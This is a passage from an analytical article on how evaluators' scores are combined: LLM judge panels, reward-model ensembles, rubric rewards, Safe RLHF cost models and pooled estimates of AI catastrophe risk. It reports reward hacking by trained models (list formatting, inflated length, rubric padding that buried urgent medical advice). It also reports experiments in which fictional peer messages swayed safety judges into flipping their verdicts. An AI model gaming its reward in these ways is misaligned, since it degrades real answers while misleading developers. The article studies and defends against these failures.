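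In a separate check, annotators found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. The sample is small, though, and in each case only one of the two annotators called the response harmful. The models may be missing harms, or people may disagree about where harm begins.

### Where an extra check changes the decision

If evaluators share a blind spot, it makes sense to add a check based on another kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tried this with seven language models that judged whether computer programs were correct. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests.

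Replacing one vote changes the tally by at most one, so it can reverse a majority decision only when the vote is 4–3. The vote was that close on 16% of the 3,241 programs. Replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on those programs and left it unchanged on the rest, so overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The effective number of votes didn't measurably change, so it can't be used to tell whether an extra check is useful.

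The panel counted the test result as one vote among seven, so the result had no effect when the vote wasn't close. The panel made 370 of its 569 mistakes on those votes. Using the test result alone would have been right 87.6% of the time, and the best single judge 87.2%.

Whether a vote is close depends on the rule. If k harm reports stop an action, one more vote can change the outcome only when there are exactly k − 1 reports. For a majority of seven evaluators, that means three reports. If a single evaluator can veto, it means none, so an extra check matters only when every evaluator has approved the action. Any harm that all the evaluators missed would also be among these approvals. A panel with a veto should therefore use its independent checks on unanimous approvals, starting with the actions that could do the most damage. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach to factual claims.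 When it estimates a high risk that judges have missed the same error, it sends the claims they accepted to be checked against evidence.

### Seeing other evaluators' views before voting

Evaluators can also acquire a shared error just before they vote. In the earlier experiment by Hu and Qu, a wrong message from fictional peers made the panel flag every harmless item. The message affected clear cases as well as borderline ones. All six models first called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe, then switched to "unsafe" after the message. Models also flipped their verdicts on 86% of the harmless items they had given the lowest possible severity score. Even without a complete consensus, a single wrong peer raised the share of flipped verdicts by about 12 percentage points in a test of four of the models.

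Social pressure can make panels less cautious as well as more cautious. On average, models gave in to 75% of pushes towards "unsafe" and 17% of pushes towards "safe", but they differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed almost every push in either direction, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B resisted most of them. A different message, in which a fictional "senior reviewer" declared harmful content safe, was much more effective at suppressing harm reports. After seeing it, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 99% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 76%. Two other models withdrew about a third, and the last two withdrew none.

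Checking for correlated errors might not reveal this problem. Hu and Qu calculated how often the panel would raise a false alarm if its members erred independently at their measured rates. When the models judged alone, the predicted rate was 8.6% and the actual rate was 21.6%, a sign of shared errors. After the misleading message, both rates were 100%, because the message had made most of the models wrong so often that a majority would have been wrong even without further correlation.

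Warning the models afterwards only partly helped. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to think independently restored 44% of its changed verdicts. It is safer to record every vote before anyone sees another evaluator's view, a discussion summary or a senior colleague's opinion.

Panel members who never communicate can't combine their private information. If only one doctor has read the older chart that records an allergy, that doctor needs to tell the others. Hu and Qu's fictional peers gave verdicts without reasons or evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing facts is harmful. A panel can vote in private, circulate the evidence without the tally or the names, and then vote again. If an evaluator withdraws a harm report after seeing new evidence, the second vote is probably better, but if there was no new evidence, the panel should keep counting the original report.

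## Reward-model ensembles

Errors shared by a panel's members do more damage when the panel's score becomes a training target. A panel that judges a single action may overrate it by bad luck, but a language model trained to maximize the panel's score will drift towards whatever answers the panel overrates. The score then keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. One common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The rule for combining them determines whether one model's low score can stop training from favouring an answer that the others rate highly.

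Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. They assume, following Bradley and Terry (1952), that

probability that answer A beats answer B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Only differences enter the formula, which is why raw rewards have no zero point. They include an arbitrary constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt and from model to model.

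Comparing the signs of raw rewards is therefore meaningless. Suppose five reward models score an answer to a medical question and also score a stock refusal:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the answer | 10 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward of the refusal | 7 | −5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Difference | +3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −6 |

The differences are Panel A's scores. Model 2 gives the answer the only negative reward but scores it above the refusal. Model 5 gives the answer a positive reward but only a 0.25% chance of beating the refusal. The minimum raw reward is −3 for the answer and −5 for the refusal, so the answer wins under that rule. But the minimum difference is −6, so the refusal wins if we use differences instead. The mean favours the answer by 0.4 either way, because the constants cancel.

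Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median and minimum are meaningless if the models add different constants to their rewards. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. This gives the models a common baseline, but because that baseline is the typical quality of the training answers, the less dangerous of two dangerous answers can still get a positive reward.

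In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead subtract the reward of a reference answer. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that", so a score of zero meant "as harmless as refusing". A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for that they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 answers sampled from the model before training. Whoever picks the reference decides what counts as harm, and a refusal is a poor choice when someone urgently needs advice. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as "factually consistent" or "not consistent", don't need a reference.

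### What each rule does with centred rewards

The table compares Panel A, treated as five centred rewards, with a panel that contains no harm report. The two right-hand columns show how much Panel A's result changes when one of its scores rises by a point, which matters because such changes guide a model's training.

| Rule | Panel A | +1, +1, +1, +1, +10 | If +3 becomes +4 | If −6 becomes −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
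| Mean | +0.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Median | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | −6 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −2.9 | −0.8 | +0.02 | +0.59 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −4.9 | −3.7 | −0.40 | +1.40 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids, log σ(score) | −6.6 | −1.3 | +0.03 | +1.00 |

A sum of log-sigmoids is always negative, so the relevant baseline is −3.5, the sum for an answer that all five models score 0. Panel A's sum is well below this baseline, and the other panel's is above it.

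When the reward is the mean of the evaluators' scores, a model in training gains as much from raising an already favorable score as from raising the score of the evaluator who reported harm by the same amount, so it will probably learn to do whichever is easier. Using the minimum score instead rewards the model only for fixing the reported harm, until another evaluator's score becomes the lowest.

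Both spread penalties have the flaw noted earlier: they can reject an answer that every member scores positively. If four scores are +1, the mean minus the standard deviation turns negative once the fifth score passes +6. Rejecting such an answer can be useful if the very high score suggests that the trained model has exploited an error in one of the reward models. But the penalty measures disagreement, so a developer who reads a negative result as a report of harm will be wrong in cases like this one.

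Spread penalties can also miss a real harm that only one member reports. If one member gives −6 and all the others give +2, the mean minus the standard deviation is negative in panels of up to 22 members but positive in a panel of 23. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, Panel A gets −0.66, but dividing all its scores by ten gives +0.03.

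### The chance of being good on every property

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid rule from a definition of success in which an answer is "good" on a property if it would beat the reference answer on that property. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of this as σ(s), where s is the centred reward. If the judgments on different properties are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the chance that an answer is good on every property is the product σ(s₁) × … × σ(sₙ).

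The logarithm comes from the way developers train language models with rewards. They usually add a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, for drifting away from the model's original behaviour. With a penalty of strength γ, the ideal result of training is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(u/γ), where u is the answer's score. For γ = 1, making answers more likely in proportion to their chance of being good on everything requires

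u = log σ(s₁) + … + log σ(sₙ)

Panel A's five probabilities are 95%, 88%, 88%, 73% and 0.25%, and their product is 0.13%. An answer that ties with every reference would have a product of 3.1%.

Wang and colleagues use two answers to show how the log-sigmoid rule differs from a plain sum. The first has a 45% chance of beating the reference on one property and a 99% chance on the other, while the second has a 90% chance on both. The centred rewards are −0.2 and 4.6 for the first answer and 2.2 and 2.2 for the second, so both add up to 4.4 and a plain sum ranks them equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.81, so the log-sigmoid rule favours the second, more balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

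High scores can offset very little under this rule, because log σ(s) is never above zero. In a panel of five, an answer that ties with every reference totals about −3.5, and an answer with one score below about −3.4 totals less than that whatever its other scores are. In a panel of twenty, the score has to be below about −13.9, because an answer that ties with all twenty references has a much smaller chance of being good on everything. The curve is also almost straight well below zero, so a score of −12 counts about twice as much as a −6, whereas SFELLA's penalty for losses grows exponentially.

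The independence assumption is reasonable for separate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but not for five models that measure the same quality. The rule combines five scores of −1 into −6.6, the same as Panel A. If the five models are near copies, the answer has a 27% chance of being good, but the rule gives 0.14% because it counts the same mild doubt five times.

The choice of reference also controls how much the rule lets high scores offset low ones. If the reference is so poor that Panel A's scores become 10, 9, 9, 8 and 1, the sum is −0.3, close to the maximum of zero, and the harm report barely affects the result. If the reference is so good that every score is far below zero, the curve is straight throughout and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum, so high scores offset low ones again.

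Wang and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both. The log-sigmoid rule did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the original model. There is little reward hacking near the original model, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain there to requiring answers to be both helpful and harmless. Further away, the weighted sum's performance collapsed. Models trained on the individual transformed rewards also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

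In a test on helpfulness, centring the rewards alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without centring made the results worse, as one would expect if raw rewards have no meaningful zero. In the tests that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, though, the reference rewards were percentiles of the rewards for the original model's own answers. A harmlessness score above zero therefore meant only that an answer was less harmful than the model's usual answers, which is a weak standard if the model is often harmful.

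### Early tests of ensembles

Two studies from 2023 compared rules for combining reward models that all estimate the same quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment to label data for ensembles of five much smaller models, which differed only in random seed. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then either picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers (best-of-n) or trained a language model by reinforcement learning.

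With best-of-n sampling and noisy labels, every ensemble rule improved the final score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Reward hacking occurred with the mean but not with the minimum or the variance penalty. Answers chosen by the mean, minimum and variance penalty still beat those chosen by single reward models at almost the same rate (57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2%, respectively).

The rules differed more under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, the mean's win rate was 50.8%, barely better than a single model, while the minimum reached 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty eliminated reward hacking on its own, but each did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members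 during training on noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty, which suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting reward models that overrated its answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries, or of 32 chatbot replies, above the original model's output. Each ensemble had five members with different pretraining.

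| Rule | Summaries, 220 million parameters | Summaries, 3 billion | Chatbot replies, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using an ensemble usually mattered more than the choice of rule for combining its scores. The cautious rules did better only for the smallest models, and caution sometimes made results worse under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty of 0.025, replies from chatbots trained on the ensemble's mean earned an average reward of 1.22 from the larger model, compared with 0.64 for training on the mean minus the standard deviation and −0.35 for training on a single reward model.

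No rule for combining the reward models' scores could stop reward hacks that every model in the ensemble rewarded. If all five models overrate lists, for example, the minimum score for a list is also too high, and the standard deviation stays small. After training on an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's replies were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality, and lost most of their numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy.

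These experiments provide little evidence about cases where one evaluator disagrees because it has information the others lack. The members of each ensemble learned the same task from the same data, so a low score from only one member was usually an error, and averaging handles that kind of noise well.

### Compensation in rubric rewards

Newer training methods often replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies to each answer. Each item serves as a narrow evaluator. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts, so an answer with a dangerous omission can still score well by satisfying easier items.

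*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this in medical advice. Training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a weighted sum raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer mentioned calling 911 only after 2,165 characters. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

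Before any training, the experimenters edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, so the incentive to do this was already present. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the sum by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then changed how the reward combined the criteria:

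| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 36.8 | 35.0 |

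A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids a group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains. Under this reward, recommending a needless risky test lowered the score by 5.8 points, whereas under the weighted sum it raised the score by 0.3. Grouping the items weakens the incentive to collect easy points, because satisfying one item earns credit only if the answer also satisfies the rest of its group.

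Giving each group partial credit did about as well (36.3) as strict all-or-nothing rules. Merging everything into one group matched the best result on the physicians' criteria but lowered the rubric score to 33.5. In about two thirds of the batches, all the sampled answers then got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them. A veto used as a training target has the same drawback, because if every answer fails, it gives no credit to the least harmful one.

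None of the new rewards restored the original model's score on the physicians' criteria. The rewards still add the groups' scores together, so a long answer can make up for failing one group by satisfying others. This isn't always harmful. Training on the weighted sum raised performance on the equivalent criteria for writing by 16 points, though it lowered performance in science and dialogue. A judge model, rather than physicians, scored the answers on the physicians' criteria.

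Another alternative to the weighted sum is to link items to their prerequisites. In an example from *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an answer shouldn't receive credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. The paper's method, GEAR, multiplies an item's probability by a factor that shrinks when its prerequisite is doubtful. If a judge gives "uses evidence" 90% and "facts are correct" 10%, the factor for a strong link is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the item counts as 0.9 × 0.28 ≈ 25%.

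In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the weighted sum and 64.0 for a hard gate, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second model. Lv and colleagues explain that hard gates are brittle because one wrong verdict from a judge removes credit that the answer deserved.

Such links can also suppress harm reports. GEAR applies some penalties only if a condition holds. For example, it penalizes missing caveats only if the answer gives medical advice. If the judge is 90% sure that the caveats are missing but wrongly puts the chance that the answer gives medical advice at 10%, the penalty shrinks by nine tenths. A panel that uses such links should check the conditions that can switch off a severe penalty.

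Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that a judge's scores separate satisfied from unsatisfied answers much more widely on some criteria than on others. Equalizing these gaps reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because scaling up the scores on a criterion with a small gap also amplifies their noise.

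Fan and colleagues had more success with clipping, which limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. Of the methods they compared, clipping ranked the answers best. However, they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer satisfied, so a fatal error counted no more than a formatting mistake. Clipping suits that definition, but if severity matters, it can discard part of a harm report, as a Winsorized mean does.

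### When pessimism comes too early

A developer can also be cautious by keeping a model close to its original behaviour before training it on learned rewards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preferences at three levels of caution, then trained each version on the mean of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of cumulative hacking was 31.1 at the lowest level of caution, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

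This is weak evidence for a general rule. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The measure adds up only the periods when the reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy, and it was behind for most of training. The proposed explanation was that caution makes a model's answers less varied, but a standard measure of variety was nearly the same for all three versions before the second stage. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test pessimistic ways of combining rewards, so their results don't count against taking the minimum. The results do give a reason to measure hacking after all training is finished, even when the first stage was cautious.

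### A separate model for harm

Some developers train a separate model for harm instead of including it in the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise.

The labels supply the missing zero point. The harm model, called a cost model, learns from the rankings in the usual way, but it is also trained to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones. This is mathematically equivalent to comparing each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. A positive cost therefore indicates harm, regardless of the other answers being compared.

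Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize helpfulness while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. That was impractical to enforce, so they constrained the average cost instead, which again lets harmless answers offset a dangerous one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets the constraint. If negative costs were counted as zero, the same ten answers would average +0.8 and fail.

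The training maximizes helpfulness minus λ times the cost, and raises λ whenever the average cost is too high. At any moment, the objective is a weighted sum. With λ = 1, an answer with helpfulness 5 and cost 3 scores 2, while a refusal with helpfulness 0 and cost −1 scores 1. The refusal scores higher only when λ exceeds 1.25. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, divides the training loss by 1 + λ, so at λ = 4 the cost gets 80% of the weight. Human evaluators found that a 7-billion-parameter model became both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of the original method.

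*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) shows that the zero point can still shift because the rankings can outweigh the labels. Five answers have five labels but ten possible comparisons. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons push some costs up, and a safe answer can end up with a positive cost. The older cost model also reacted to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith because a lock can't realistically be picked without tools.

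Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safety labels alone, and it scored the same reply 0.05. They also replaced the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds a threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty weight of 1,000 guarantees that the best solution exceeds the threshold by at most 0.01, but in practice they used a moderate weight. People preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. The labels count anything that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so the classifier will raise false alarms about legitimate requests. The constraint still applies to the average, so with a threshold of 0.1, nine answers at 0.01 and one at 0.90 would pass.

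Later methods change the constraint or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the language model's weights and instead trades reward against cost as the model generates an answer. It also describes SafeDPO, which pursues the same goal as Safe RLHF through supervised learning, and HC-RLHF, which replaces the constraint on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee. A fourth method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. This is the most promising change for preserving harm signals, because a single answer with a cost of +8 can show up in the distribution even when the average cost is −0.1.

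## Pooling estimates of risk

A pooled probability can hide the warning of one very worried expert, just as a limit on average harm can let through one very dangerous answer. The choice of pooling rule matters most for rare catastrophes, because estimates of their probability can differ by a factor of a million or more.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected analogies for the risk from AI. One treats humans as a newly superintelligent species and uses land use, animal biomass and declines in wildlife to measure the share of the world's resources they took over. The resulting estimates ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, about 400 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%.

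When the estimates are closer together, the pooling rule makes little difference. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published four members' estimates of the chance of a third world war: 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%. Their geometric mean is 15%, their arithmetic mean 18% and their median 11%.

### Which rule forecasts best

*Aggregating forecasts*, an online post, makes the case for the geometric mean of the odds, which is the geometric pool. Besides the rule's consistency when shared evidence arrives, the case rests on a record of accuracy. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their rule beat several common ones, including the mean and the median. It takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power:

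pooled odds = (geometric mean of the odds)^a

A value of a above 1 pushes the pooled probability away from 50%, which forecasters call "extremizing". The reasoning is that each expert has only part of the evidence and so gives an estimate too close to 50%. The best value of a for these data was between 1.161 and 3.921.

Forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also favour geometric pooling. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

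| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized (a = 2.5) | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean more than replacing it with the geometric pool did. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 made the log scores worse. A power of 1.5 improved on the plain geometric pool for recent questions, but anyone who tries several powers on questions that have already resolved will usually find one that looks good. Metaculus forecasters were much more underconfident before 2020 than just afterwards, so a power fitted to the older questions would have overcorrected forecasts on the newer ones.

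Extremizing is a serious threat to a minority report of harm. Panel B, with one estimate of 90% and four of 5% or less, had a geometric pool of 9.2%. Because this is below 50%, extremizing pushes it down, to 0.3% if a = 2.5. But 50% is a strange starting point for a rare disaster. A reply to *Aggregating forecasts* suggests treating the historical base rate as the evidence that forecasters share, and each forecaster's departure from it as their own evidence. A panel that does this should push the pool away from the base rate:

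pooled odds = base odds × (geometric mean of the odds ÷ base odds)^a

| Power a | Panel B, pushed away from 50% | Panel B, pushed away from a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.3% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 98.4% |

With five evaluators, a power of 5 gives the multiplicative pool. Smaller powers allow for overlap in the evaluators' evidence. Extremizing raises a pooled estimate that is above the base rate and lowers one that is below it, so a panel that extremizes without choosing a base rate uses 50% by default.

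Accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare catastrophes. Suppose each of many disasters has a 1% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 1% will have an expected Brier score only 0.0001 better than one who always says 0.01%, although the second understates the risk a hundredfold. The expected difference in log score is larger, at 0.036, but only because the second forecaster receives a large penalty when a disaster happens. Until one happens, the second forecaster has the better score on both measures.

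The best pooling rule also depends on which of the two scores is used. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10% and 50%, and the alternative to pooling is to pick one of them at random. Their arithmetic mean, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. For the log score, the geometric pool, 25%, guarantees the largest improvement, 0.11. Someone who uses the log score because they care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has a reason to prefer geometric pooling, though on the Metaculus questions geometric pooling did better on both scores.

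### When one expert's near-zero shouldn't settle the matter

Critics of geometric pooling object that a good forecast score isn't the goal when the probability will be used to make a decision. Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million and success would be worth $500 million. One expert gives it a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, so the trial is worth about $25 million on average and should go ahead. The geometric pool is 1.04%, so the trial is worth about $5.2 million, which is less than it costs.

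Suppose the second expert says one in a billion instead. The mean barely changes, and the trial is still worth $25 million. The geometric pool falls to about one in 100,000, so success would have to be worth about $950 billion to justify spending the same $10 million. That seems absurd if there is a fair chance that the first expert is right. The same argument applies to a $10 million precaution against a $500 million disaster. The geometric pool would let one complacent expert cancel the other's warning.

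Defenders of geometric pooling reply that a well-calibrated forecaster wouldn't say "one in a billion" without overwhelming evidence, and that someone willing to bet at those odds probably knows something. This is a good reply for forecasters with long records, but a poor one for scientists and engineers who calculate a tiny probability from a model without allowing for mistakes in the model. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the true probability would then be 10%, the estimate should be at least 0.1%.

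How a panel should pool its experts' probabilities depends on where those probabilities come from. If they rest on rival assumptions and only one set can be true, the panel should average the probabilities, weighting each by how much the panel trusts the assumptions behind it. If each expert has already weighed the rival assumptions and they differ because they have seen different evidence, geometric pooling makes more sense.

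AI risk may be closer to the first case. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster expected future AI to be a tool that we can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other expected it to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. Suppose the first view implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the second implies 30%. If we weight the two views equally, the mean is 15% and the geometric pool is 2%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 15%, because it preserves the large expected loss under the second view.

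Field's clusters are patterns of correlation among answers, and only about a tenth of those invited took part, so the clusters don't prove that experts fall into two distinct groups. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, so some of the disagreement may come from unequal information. If it does, the panel should share the arguments before pooling estimates.

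### Annual risks and expected lifetimes

The mean of the probabilities can mislead too. Suppose one expert puts an institution's chance of failing in any given year at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, and an institution with that risk every year would last 19.8 years on average. The geometric pool is 1.04%, which implies about 96 years (a plain geometric mean of the two probabilities gives exactly 100). But if one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected lifetime is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505 years.

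| | Fails in year 1 | Fails within 10 years | Fails within 100 years | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, 10% a year | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 10 years |
| Second expert, 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| Mean used every year, 5.05% | 5.05% | 40% | 99.4% | 19.8 years |
| Geometric pool used every year, 1.04% | 1.04% | 10% | 65% | 96 years |
| Average of the two experts' answers | 5.05% | 33% | 55% | 505 years |

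The mean of 5.05% is right for the first year but increasingly too high after that, because each year without failure is evidence for the second expert. After ten such years, the weight on the first expert's estimate has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the risk for the next year has fallen to 2.7%.

A panel should therefore average the quantity that its decision depends on. If it is deciding whether to buy insurance for this year, it should average the experts' probabilities of failure this year. If it is considering an endowment whose value grows with the institution's lifetime, it should calculate the institution's expected lifetime from each expert's estimate and average those lifetimes. No single annual probability gives the right answer to both questions. The geometric pool is appropriate when the experts hold different evidence about one constant risk. In that case, the panel should pool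 the annual risks first and calculate the expected lifetime from the result.

These averages all assume that the experts' numbers deserve equal trust. Averaging consequences gives the most influence to whichever expert predicts the larger one, so the 505 years come almost entirely from the optimist, just as the 5.05% comes almost entirely from the pessimist.

### What a published median hides

Surveys of AI risk often publish only one kind of summary. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The median would still have been 5% whether everyone above it had said 6% or 96%.

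*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of the researchers in that survey, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. For the wording that produced 51.4%, the median must have been at least 10%, so a change in wording can double the headline figure.

More recent panels cover different people and different disasters. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more. Most of these people had already decided that the danger was worth working on, so their answers show how much concerned specialists disagree but don't represent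 AI experts in general. The audience at a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was also self-selected, and its mean estimate before the event was 50.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It gives these median estimates:

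| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median of 10% means only that half the experts said 10% or less and half said 10% or more. The mean could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. For the 0.08% estimate, it could be anywhere from 0.04% to just over 50%. The expected number of deaths depends most on the highest estimates, and the median doesn't reflect how high those are.

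*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports means instead. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further steps against it, then saw each other's reasons and revised their estimates. The highest mean was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for dangerous AI capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks had a mean of 21.0%, and 18 of the 24 risks had means of 10% or more.

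The confidence interval measures uncertainty about the mean, so it narrows as a panel grows even if the members disagree just as much. A mean of about 21% could come from experts who all say 21%, or from a panel in which a fifth say 90% and the rest say 4%. Saeri and colleagues posted their data publicly, so readers can check which case is closer to what their experts said. For other questions, such as who is most vulnerable, they counted a panel as reaching consensus if 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale, even if the other 10% were far from it.

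Part of the gap between 21.5% and the 1% or less in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes from different definitions of catastrophe, not from the pooling rule. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, whereas the Institute's figure is for the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. The Institute's panel gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

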